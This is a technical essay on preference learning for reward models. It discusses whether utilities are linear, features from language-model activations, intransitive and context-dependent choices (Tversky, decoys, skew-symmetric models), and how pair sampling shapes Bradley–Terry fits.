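Adding squared terms made predictions worse for the food and trolley choices, but this is only weak evidence that those utilities are linear. The food model has 14 weights with squared terms, and each person made 45 choices. The trolley data come from the Moral Machine, an online survey with 20 types of character. Even the linear model did badly there, with an average log loss of 1.005, compared with 0.693 for giving every choice a probability of one half. Adding squared terms raised the loss to 2.024, and a model with all 190 products of two character types scored 1.976. With so few choices per person, such a test would probably miss a real interaction. The evidence is mixed for LLM responses, where squared terms raised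 accuracy but slightly worsened the log loss.

The kidney dataset is the only one with hundreds of choices per person, and the only one where adding squared features clearly helped. This doesn't prove that more data would reveal curved utilities everywhere, since the kidney features are also unusually simple numbers.

 

Using a curved utility instead of a linear one may not change many decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare a system would lose by acting on the linear utilities if the curved ones were right. The loss was 1.1% for the kidney choices and at most 4.0% in the other data. Most curves are nearly straight over a narrow range, and when one option is better on most features, both models pick it. But these figures only cover choices similar to those in the data. If readers like brevity only up to a point and the data contain few answers beyond it, a linear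 reward will keep rising as answers get shorter, and an LLM trained on it may learn to give one-word answers.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) modelled each participant's kidney-allocation decisions separately, with 15 participants in one study and 40 in another. Its models, which aim to follow people's decision processes, were at least as accurate as logistic models and decision trees. A linear model may still do equally well for some people.

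In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked participants which features of a patient mattered, then presented two patients who differed in only two of those features, with one feature favouring each patient. A participant's choice bounds their exchange rate between the two features. Asking again with both patients much older, or both much longer on the waiting list, would test more directly whether that rate stays constant.

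### Features from a language model's last layer

Developers who use a frozen network hope that its last layer already contains the features they need. The linear representation hypothesis gives some reason to expect this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of LLM theory, describes it as the hypothesis that networks encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. If the network encodes correctness this way, a weighted sum of the activations can measure it.

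*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites experiments in which linear probes, small models trained to predict one quantity from another model's activations, recovered places and dates and separated true statements from false ones across many topics. It also describes a formal theory of concepts defined by pairs of words, such as "male" and "female". The theory's guarantees hold only for the last layer, which is the layer a reward model uses, but the correctness of a long answer is much less clearly defined than a contrast between two words.

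A failed probe may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. The same survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. A piece's colour depends on the interaction between whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, and the network had evidently stored the simpler fact of whether it belongs to the current player.

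The hypothesis could be true without utility being linear. If the network has directions for correctness and brevity, a linear reward can add the two in any proportion, but to represent a reader who likes balance, it also needs a direction for their product. The network may have one, perhaps because people often write about whether an answer is concise and complete, but the hypothesis doesn't guarantee it.

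Direct evidence on preferences is weaker than the evidence on places and dates. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe identified the reply a person preferred in about 61% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A nonlinear model reached about 65%. Most of the information needed to predict people's choices was therefore missing or hard for either model to extract. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a stronger signal, with correlations of about 0.6 even in an early layer, but it appears to concern the language model's own preferences, which may differ from its users'.

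*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared small reward models trained on a language model's frozen features with reward models that adapted the language model too. The prompts came from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and existing reward models supplied the labels instead of people. The small models matched the larger ones on harmlessness and still performed well when labels were few or noisy. On helpfulness, they did worse than a 2-billion-parameter model adapted with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. That model also gained more from extra and better labels. The small models were neural networks and decision trees, which can already represent curves and interactions, so their shortfall suggests that the frozen features were the problem and that replacing a linear last layer with a more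 flexible one might not have solved it.

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by also training the layers below the linear last layer. Those layers can learn to compute features such as a product or a distance from an ideal, so the utility is no longer limited to weighted sums of features fixed in advance.

### Features with names

Another approach keeps the utility linear but uses a few features that people would recognise. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked an LLM for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then had it condense the reasons into ten named features, which for films included emotional depth and humour. The LLM then compared options on each feature, and the researchers fitted a BTL model to these comparisons to score the options. They used regression to find the direction in a frozen network's 4,096-number representation of the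 options that best predicted each feature's scores. A person's utility is then a weighted sum of ten numbers instead of 4,096.

Two preregistered experiments tested the method, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and the other with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Among the roughly 150 people in each experiment who gave no other feedback, the named features predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Compared with a stronger baseline, the ten directions along which the options varied most, the named features did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films.

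LLM responses are harder for the method. Fifteen named features, such as conciseness, clarity and depth, covered only 6% of the variation between responses, whereas ten features covered about 15% of the variation between dilemmas or films. The response features also overlapped more with one another. A linear model on these features cannot learn about anything they leave out, though this is not a problem if the rest of the variation doesn't affect people's choices.

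In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) checked whether such a method finds the right features. They generated 200 cover letters that differed in planted features, such as years of experience and level of education, and had an LLM explain how pairs of letters differed. A statistical model then combined the explanations into scores, allowing for the LLM's tendency to favour the first or second letter and to mention some features more readily than others. The method recovered all the planted features, while an LLM that read the whole set at once missed some and merged others. The planted features were nearly uncorrelated, which made them easier to separate than the qualities of real letters, where experience and prestige often go together.

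Names let people correct a model, but people may approve of an explanation that does not improve it. Other groups in Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas's experiments saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could confirm or remove it. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas. It made no detectable difference for films, yet participants preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes to those from the model without feedback.

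## Choices that depend on which alternatives are shown

The context that a preference depends on may be the prompt, the opposing option, or the wider menu and its layout. Features can account for the prompt by combining it with the answer. The opposing option and the menu are harder to handle, because no choice of φ lets an answer's score change with the answers shown beside it.

### Tversky's gambles

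The reader who ignores one-point differences in correctness but not two-point ones has cyclic preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, and in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) he designed five gambles to detect people using it.

| Payoff | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
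| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Participants read the payoffs as numbers but saw the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by probability. Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary session, and the eight who showed this pattern came back for five weekly sessions. They faced each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to hide the repetition.

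One participant chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 one 75% of the time, $4.75 over $4.50 85% of the time, $4.50 over $4.25 80% of the time, and $4.25 over $4.00 85% of the time. Adding the log-odds of these choices gives a BTL prediction that the participant would choose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one 99.7% of the time, but they did so 15% of the time.

Six of the eight participants produced cycles. For five of them, Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that a person who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also chooses a over c at least half the time. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly but was not sure it could lead to a cycle. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

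In a further group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when the probabilities were further apart. Tversky was looking for conditions that produce cycles and did not claim to show how common they are elsewhere.

### Are the cycles real?

Critics disputed both Tversky's statistics and his interpretation. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had used the wrong distribution for his test. Under their cautious correction, only one of the eight participants showed a statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

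Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that a person's choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. They imagine a student whose adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. The adviser's ranking of the places is consistent on any one day, but it changes because the adviser teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building on each of those days. The distances work out so that the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

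They therefore prefer a different test. If a person has some strict ranking at every moment, but the ranking may change, then for any three options

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks a over b and b over c 90% of the time, but a over c only 70% of the time, fails with a total of 1.1, although their majority choices contain no cycle. Only one of Tversky's participants clearly failed this test, and another was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected in advance, using updated payoffs and two further sets of gambles. Only one student violated the inequality significantly.

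More recent work supports Tversky. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used newer methods to reanalyse Tversky's data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. Three of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Across all five studies, models that produce cycles had the best support for 41 of 116 people, even when compared with transitive models. For 26 of the 41, the fitted probabilities also broke the inequality above, so switching between consistent rankings would not explain their choices.

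The 116 include 26 people whom the original researchers screened out as unlikely to cycle, and for whom there are no data. Among the other 90, the share is 46%, but some of them took part because they had already shown the pattern. The best evidence that the cycles were not just noise is that they were predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would contain cycles. The Bayesian analysis favoured a cyclic model for 20 of the 29 people they expected to cycle, and for five of the other 31. A substantial minority of people therefore seem to choose in cycles among gambles built to produce them.

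The disagreement about the adviser matters less for the BTL model than for theories of rationality, because BTL implies both weak stochastic transitivity and the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues prefer. A violation of either rules BTL out. The adviser's choices are also inconsistent with BTL, since no three scores can make each place beat the next in the cycle two-thirds of the time. If the analyst knows which day it is, including the day in x solves the problem. If not, a scalar score cannot represent the choices, even though the adviser is rational.

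### Comparing only what stands out

Cycles are the most dramatic failure of a scalar score, but probably not the most common. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2017) asked people which of two US legislative districts was more compact. For three districts, A, B and C, respondents picked A over B 100% of the time, B over C 67%, and A over C 70%.

These preferences contain no cycle, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity, which here requires A to beat C at least as often as it beats B. Changing the logistic curve would not fix this or any other violation of the condition. Even if A truly beat B only 95% of the time, the BTL model would predict that A beats C 97% or 98% of the time.

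Bower and Balzano attribute the pattern to which differences people notice. B and C both differ from A in how far they are from convex, and people see this at once. B and C differ little from each other in convexity, so people comparing them have to consider everything else. Of the 48 sets of three districts they could check, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and none violated weak stochastic transitivity. Each pair received only about 55 judgements on average, so chance may account for some of the 17 violations, but it could hardly explain a gap of 30 points.

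Their salient-feature model keeps one set of weights but lets the pair determine which features count. For each pair, it selects the t features on which the two options differ most, and applies the linear BTL model to those alone:

P(a chosen over b) = σ(the sum of w_k (φ_k(a) − φ_k(b)) over the selected features k).

When t is smaller than the number of features, the model can produce cycles. For example, a reader with weights (1, 0.5, 0.5) might compare three answers scored on correctness, brevity and warmth by considering only the largest difference.

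| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Warmth | Utility, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |

E and F differ most in correctness, where E leads by 3, so the reader picks E with probability σ(3) = 0.95. F and G differ most in brevity, and the reader picks F with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82. G and E differ most in warmth, and the reader picks G, again with probability 0.82. But if the reader considered every feature, they would rank E first, then G, then F.

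The example needs three features. With only two, the same feature must decide at least two of the three pairs in any cycle. If E beats F and F beats G on correctness, the correctness gap between E and G is the sum of those two gaps. It is therefore still larger than the gap on the other feature, so E beats G.

Bower and Balzano fitted the salient-feature model to 5,150 comparisons of districts with 27 features each, then tested it on seven sets of people's full rankings. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. The salient-feature model did better than the linear BTL model on six of the seven sets. Its average tau was 0.35, compared with 0.21 for linear BTL and 0.28 for RankNet, a neural network that gives each district a scalar score. RankNet can represent curves and interactions but still scored below the salient-feature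 model on average, so the linear model's poor results do not seem to be due only to missing features.

On a second dataset, in which people judged which of two shoes was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable, accounting for context made no useful difference. The salient-feature and linear models were within two percentage points of each other on all eight tests, and both averaged about 68% accuracy. Context effects evidently depend on the task. The selection rule is somewhat arbitrary, because measuring brevity in words instead of points could change which difference is largest.

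### Linear weights do not rule out cycles

Fitting the salient-feature model is still logistic regression. For each comparison, the analyst computes the feature difference, sets the unselected entries to zero, and minimises the same convex loss as before. More generally, we can describe each pair by any list of numbers ψ(x, a, b) that changes sign when a and b swap places, and let

log-odds of a over b = w · ψ(x, a, b).

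The loss is convex in w for any such ψ. The linear BTL model is the case where ψ(x, a, b) = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). These differences add along a chain of options, so the log-odds do too. Cycles are therefore impossible because ψ is a plain difference, not because the model is linear in the weights.

Tversky's gambles are a very small example. Ranyard and colleagues model the log-odds of choosing the higher-payoff gamble as α + βd, where d is the number of steps between the two gambles in the list. For the participant described earlier, the best fit is 2.52 − 0.98d.

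| Steps apart | Fitted rate of choosing the higher payoff | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

Two weights, α and β, reproduce all ten choice rates quite closely, including the cycle. If each gamble had a scalar score, the log-odds for two steps would equal the sum of the log-odds for two single steps. Then α + 2β would equal 2α + 2β, so α would be zero. The constant α favors the gamble with the higher payoff, like a home advantage, and matters most when the gambles differ little in other ways.

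Ranyard and colleagues also tried a version closer to Tversky's original rule, in which the log-odds jump from one value to another at a threshold distance. This version had clearly better support than the straight line for only four people, while the reverse was true for 31. Most people who choose in cycles therefore seem to weigh the differences against each other rather than ignore the small ones.

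Allowing for cycles need not make the model harder to fit, but someone has to choose the pair features. Bower and Balzano assume that the rule for selecting features is known, and leave learning it from data to future work.

### Skew-symmetric models for chatbot answers

A reward network could read both answers together and return the log-odds directly. That would allow any pattern of preferences, but ranking 100 answers would mean running the network on all 4,950 pairs. Skew-symmetric models avoid this. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the General Preference Model (GPM) turns each answer into a short vector v, and sets

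log-odds of a over b = v_aᵀ W v_b, where Wᵀ = −W.

Because of the condition on W, swapping the answers changes the sign. The network has to process each answer only once, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

In two dimensions, we can picture each answer as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a clock. The log-odds that one answer beats another are a constant times the sine of the angle between their arrows, so each answer beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it. Arrows at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each answer beats the next with probability 0.70 if the constant is 1. No fourth arrow can beat all three, because they don't fit in one half of the clock. Huang and colleagues prove that with more dimensions, an answer can beat every member of a cycle, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are some cycles for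 which no such answer can exist.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model therefore adds a scalar reward:

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + v_aᵀ W v_b.

This relies on the fact that any set of log-odds can be split in exactly one way into score differences and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every option. An option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, including itself, which counts as zero. For the reader who compares E, F and G on one feature at a time, the scores are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

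| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| E over F | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| F over G | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| G over E | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) measure how far preferences are from the BTL form by the largest error left by the best choice of scores. Here that error is 2, the strength of the cycle. They show that when this error is small, methods that keep the cyclic part of the preferences train nearly the same language model as ordinary RLHF.

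Huang and colleagues trained all three models on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick a good answer from several. The figures for GPM and HRC are the better results from two vector sizes.

| Base model | BTL | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

HRC scores 1.7 points higher than BTL with the smaller base model and 0.85 points higher with the larger one. These gains are small and may not come from cycles at all. Removing one of HRC's design constraints raised the larger model's score by 0.58 points in one configuration and lowered it by 0.97 in another, so minor design choices matter about as much as the cyclic part. If W captured only cycles, the vectors should also average to zero, but they did not, and Huang and colleagues accept that this part of the model may have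 learned some ordinary ranking. The benchmark also mostly tests ranking, since it separates good answers from bad ones.

The gains were larger when they used the preference models to train an LLM. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, HRC and a new training method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 40.9% for BTL and an older method. But because the training method also changed, the preference model may not explain the whole gain, and the answers were judged by LLMs. The experiments show that developers can add a cyclic part with little extra computation and no loss of accuracy, but they give little evidence about how often people's preferences among chatbot answers form cycles. Measuring that would require asking the same person to compare each pair among three answers several times.

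Developers also have to decide what an LLM should do about a cycle, where every answer loses to some other answer and so none is best. Nash learning, a common approach, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For E, F and G, that mixture is 29% E, 29% F and 42% G. F appears as often as E, although this reader would rank F last after considering every feature.

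Bower and Balzano treat such a cycle as a distortion of a true ranking, and would train on that ranking. Huang and colleagues treat it as a preference that the model should represent. The first view seems right when people have overlooked something they care about, as with E, F and G. The second is more plausible when options are good for different purposes, though adding a feature for the purpose to the model would then be even better.

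### Red buses, blue buses and decoys

Luce's rule can also mispredict choices when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter who doesn't care about the colour of a bus is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. We would expect a 50% chance of driving and 25% for each bus. Under Luce's rule, however, adding the blue bus cannot change the odds between the car and the red bus. All three options therefore have equal strength, and the predicted chance of driving falls to 33%.

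The problem comes from the assumption that the noise terms are independent. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, makes the blue bus attractive too. Economists often use a nested logit model instead, in which the two buses share part of their noise and so compete mainly with each other.

Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, as Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982. When they added a decoy that was clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other, the option that beat the decoy gained share. This is called the attraction effect. Shared noise can't explain it, because people would still choose the option they value most, so adding an option could never raise another's share. With our reader's weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, A, at (3, 1), beats C,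 at (1, 3), 73% of the time. An answer at (2, 1) would be a decoy for A, because it is less correct and no briefer. Under Luce's rule, adding it lowers A's share to 58%, whereas an attraction effect would raise it above 73%.

In 1989, Itamar Simonson described the related compromise effect, in which an option tends to gain share when it is the middle one on the menu. For instance, adding C to a menu of A and B makes B the compromise between a correct, long answer and a short, mostly wrong one, so B may gain share from A. Simonson found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others, which may be relevant to labellers who have to write down their reasons.

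Other researchers have questioned how general the attraction effect is. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that they could produce it when numbers described the options, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also rarely produced it with more realistic descriptions. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect appears only if people notice that the decoy is worse and do not already have a firm preference. Both sides' findings suggest that the effect would be weaker for chatbot answers than for tables of prices and quality scores, since people have to do some reading to see that one long text is worse than another in every respect.

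### Letting the menu change the weights

In 2019, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander proposed a model in which every option on the menu can raise or lower the utility of every other. The model learns these effects for particular options and doesn't use their features, so it cannot predict choices among new options, as Bower and Balzano point out. It is therefore unsuitable for learning preferences between chatbot answers, which are nearly always new.

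Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, from 2021, uses features. The weights depend on the average features of the menu, φ̄:

utility of y on the menu = (w + Mφ̄) · φ(y),

where M is a table of numbers showing how the average of each feature changes the weight on each other feature. The loss is still convex. Suppose that a reader gives correctness a weight of 1 and cares more about brevity when most of the answers are correct, so that the weight on brevity is half the menu's average correctness minus 0.5. If the menu is A and B, the average correctness is 2.5, the weight on brevity is 0.75, and the log-odds of A over B are 0.25. When C joins them, the average falls to 2, the weight falls to 0.5, and the log-odds rise to 0.5.

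This model also affects choices from pairs. Write c for correctness and b for brevity, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two answers. The average correctness multiplies the difference in brevity, which gives a term proportional to

(c₁ + c₂)(b₁ − b₂) = (c₁b₁ − c₂b₂) + (c₂b₁ − c₁b₂).

The first bracket on the right is the difference in the product of correctness and brevity, and a scalar score can include that product as a feature. The second bracket is skew-symmetric, and in general no scalar score can reproduce it. For this reader, the log-odds are 1 for D over A and 0.25 for A over B, so the BTL model predicts log-odds of 1.25 for D over B, a probability of 78%. The context model gives log-odds of 1, or 73%. For pairs, this kind of menu effect therefore consists of an interaction between features and a skew-symmetric part of the kind GPM fits.

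### When menus matter for paired data

A third option cannot interfere if labellers see only two answers at a time and the developer only wants to predict choices between two answers. BTL scores of zero for the car and both buses match every pair. They give wrong predictions only for a choice among all three. The final stage of RLHF does not have this problem either. If an answer has two equally good wordings, and the reference model divides the answer's probability between them, their combined probability after training is the same as if there were only one wording.

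Near-duplicates can still distort predictions when answers are compared in pairs, because their shared noise cancels. D is as correct as A and briefer, so a reader who likes both qualities might pick D over A 95% of the time. If the same reader picks A over C 73% of the time, the BTL model predicts 98% for D over C. But D and C differ in many ways that make the choice less certain, and the true figure might be only 82%. A developer who compares many slightly edited versions of the same answer may therefore overestimate how much the edits matter.

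Rankings are more exposed to this problem than pairwise comparisons, because the labeller sees several answers at once. Suppose that a labeller ranks the car and the two buses, always puts the buses next to each other, and puts the car first half the time and last half the time. If the rankings are split into pairs, the fitted model correctly gives the car a 50% chance of beating each bus. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole rankings gives the car only a 44% chance, because the model cannot represent an option that comes first half the time and last the other half. Near-duplicates are therefore another reason to split rankings into pairs.

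Splitting does not remove attraction or compromise effects, however, because these change the order in which the labeller puts two answers. The district data suggest that the other options shown can reverse the order of two options. Bower and Balzano found 20 pairs of districts that people had both compared directly and ranked among others. In four of these pairs, the district that usually won the direct comparison usually came lower in the rankings. A developer who mixes direct comparisons with pairs taken from rankings could check for such reversals by having labellers judge some pairs both ways.

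### Which answer comes first

The order of two answers on the screen is also part of the context, but it is a much smaller problem for the model. If people favour whichever answer comes first, an intercept γ can represent this, as it does home advantage in sport. Each answer still has a single scalar score.

Ignoring the order in which answers are shown can make preferences look cyclic when they aren't. Suppose three answers are equally good and γ, the utility added to whichever answer is shown first, is 0.5. If the first answer always appears before the second, the second before the third, and the third before the first, each beats the next 62% of the time. Tversky guarded against this by randomising which gamble appeared on the left.

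Randomising the order removes the false cycle, but leaving γ out of the model still biases the estimated differences in utility. Suppose a is better than b by 1 unit, and γ is 1. People pick a 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 69%. A model without an intercept would estimate the difference as 0.8 instead of 1. Recording the order and fitting γ avoids this bias. The developer can also check whether one intercept is enough by adding the product of position and length as a feature, since people may favour the first answer more strongly when both are long and they are tired of reading.

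## What the fitted model means when its assumptions are false

Fitting software returns weights whether or not the model is true. No linear utility of correctness and brevity can reproduce the choices of a reader who likes balanced answers, and no scalar score can reproduce a cycle of preferences. If we fit the linear BTL model to such choices, the estimates still converge, as the data grow, to the weights whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. Which weights are closest depends on which pairs people compared.

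### The closest predictions available

Suppose people choose a over b with probability p and the model predicts q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

is the average extra loss per comparison from predicting q instead of p. It is zero only when q equals p. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited data the BTL fit minimises the average of this divergence over the compared pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If some scores reproduce every probability, the fit finds them. Otherwise it is a compromise in which frequent pairs count for more.

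The reader who likes balance gives A, B and C utilities of 6.5, 7 and 5.5. Comparisons among these answers reveal only the difference between the two weights, and its estimate varies widely with the pairs we collect:

| Pairs compared | Correctness weight minus brevity weight |
|---|---|
| Only A with B | −0.5 |
| Only B with C | 1.5 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.46 |

A developer who compared only A with B would conclude that this reader cares more about brevity, and one who compared only B with C would conclude the opposite. With enough data, both would have narrow confidence intervals. The choice of pairs affects only how precisely we learn the identifiable weights when the model is true, but it also affects the values the estimates converge to when the model is false.

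Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation. They altered the choice probabilities of a BTL model so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, a small network's scores approached those best-fitting scores under both sets of probabilities. The average error in its predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points with the original set, but only to 6.6 points with the altered set.

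They also trained four versions of a linear last layer on the frozen features of Llama 3.1 8B, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested all four on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82.2% for the version trained on UltraFeedback, 78.4% for the one trained on SHP, and about 74% for each of the two trained on datasets that focus on safety. The datasets differ in their labellers and prompts as well as their pairs, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of pair selection.

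### A cycle made by three consistent people

Some cycles come from how a person compares options, but pooling people's preferences can produce one even when each person is consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example of three equal groups with rotated rankings. Suppose three colleagues are choosing lunch. Ann ranks pizza first, then curry, then noodles. Ben's order is curry, noodles, pizza, and Cara's is noodles, pizza, curry. Two of the three prefer pizza to curry, two prefer curry to noodles, and two prefer noodles to pizza.

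If a random colleague makes each choice, every dish beats the next with probability two-thirds. If we compare each pair equally often, the best BTL fit gives all three dishes the same score. Now suppose we compare pizza with curry ten times as often as either other pair.

| Choice | True probability | Balanced data | Ten times as much pizza against curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza over curry | 67% | 50% | 64% |
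| Curry over noodles | 67% | 50% | 43% |
| Noodles over pizza | 67% | 50% | 43% |

The fitted ranking is now pizza, noodles, curry, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs. If we had oversampled curry against noodles, curry would have come first, and if we had oversampled noodles against pizza, noodles would have come first. Even a slight imbalance towards one pair produces a strict ranking, and the choice of pair determines which ranking it is, not the colleagues' tastes.

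Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two LLMs, ranks the LLMs by their BTL scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that this method assumes the site samples pairs without bias. If users' preferences among LLMs do not fit the BTL model, changing which LLMs are compared with each other can change the ranking even if no user's opinion has changed.

RLHF data usually contain one label per pair, which can hide a cycle. If a colleague chosen at random for each pair of dishes judges it once, the three labels form a cycle only a third of the time and otherwise look like a consistent ranking. Xiao et al. see an advantage in single labels. They prove that if each pair has one label and some option wins all its comparisons, the fit puts that option first, whereas a fit to the proportions from many labellers can fail to put the majority's favourite first. But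 this guarantee applies only to the recorded labels, and a colleague's label contradicts the majority a third of the time.

### Collecting data that fit the model exactly

Pukdee and colleagues also found a condition on the data that makes the BTL model exactly right. It holds if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently of each other. Let p₊(y) be the probability that the winner is y, and p₋(y) the probability that the loser is y. Then the odds that a record of a and b shows a as the winner are

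p₊(a) p₋(b) / (p₊(b) p₋(a)),

which is the ratio of two strengths, p₊(a)/p₋(a) and p₊(b)/p₋(b). This is Bradley and Terry's formula, with utility log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

A developer can make the condition true by having a strong LLM write every "preferred" answer and a weak LLM write every "rejected" one. Suppose the strong LLM writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weak LLM writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The scores are then 0.92, 0 and −0.92. A record in which A wins and C loses has probability 0.25, and the reverse has probability 0.04. The log-odds are therefore 1.83, which equals the difference between the scores of A and C, apart from rounding.

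However, nobody in this procedure expresses a preference. The score measures how much more typical an answer is of the strong LLM than of the weak one. If the strong LLM writes longer answers, the reward will increase with length, and the model will still fit these data perfectly.

If the preferred and rejected answers are independent, the BTL form is guaranteed. Independence fails when a developer makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the winner then depends on the loser. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence of this kind as a warning that the BTL model may be wrong. This warning is unreliable because winners and losers can be dependent even when the model is true. For example, when a labeller follows the BTL rule exactly and compares pairs of randomly drawn answers, an answer that beat an excellent one is probably good itself.

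### Loss from the features and loss from the single score

A fit can miss the true probabilities because the features do not distinguish answers that people treat differently, or because no scores could match the preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these causes. Let p be the true pooled probability for a pair, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that have the same features. For any score computed from the features,

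excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(difference in scores)).

The excess loss is the model's loss minus the loss of a model that predicts every p exactly. Dong and colleagues call the first average the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost.

Suppose the only feature of our three dishes is whether they come in a bowl, as curry and noodles do. Pizza beats curry two-thirds of the time and noodles one-third of the time, so on average it beats a dish in a bowl half the time. Equal scores match p̃ exactly, so all the loss is embedding loss. If we add a feature that distinguishes curry from noodles, p̃ becomes equal to p and the embedding loss disappears. But p̃ now contains the cycle, which no scores can match, so all the loss is agreement cost.

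Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the total. For scores whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃, and any margin δ between 0 and 0.5,

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ² / 2) × K, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. K is the chance that three randomly drawn options form a cycle in which, according to p̃, each beats the next with probability at least 0.5 + δ. K weights each cycle by the smallest p̃(1 − p̃) among its pairs. Finer features can only lower e, and can only raise the level of K that the theory guarantees. Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest features may not be the best ones.

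However, finer features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a score need not depend on the new distinctions. If we draw two dishes at random, allowing repeats, the lowest excess loss is 0.038 both with the bowl feature alone and with features that separate all three dishes. With δ set at one-sixth, moving from the bowl feature to the finer features reduces the lower bound from 0.037 to 0.012. The extra feature moves the loss from one term to the other and makes the bound looser.

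Dong and colleagues grouped jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers by features from a pretrained sentence encoder, and gave each group one score. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The best achievable total cannot rise as features are added, so the observed rise must have another cause, such as gradient descent that stopped early. In the DPO experiments, the policy was not refitted for each set of features, so the scores were not necessarily the best available. Limited data are a better reason than this minimum to avoid too many features.

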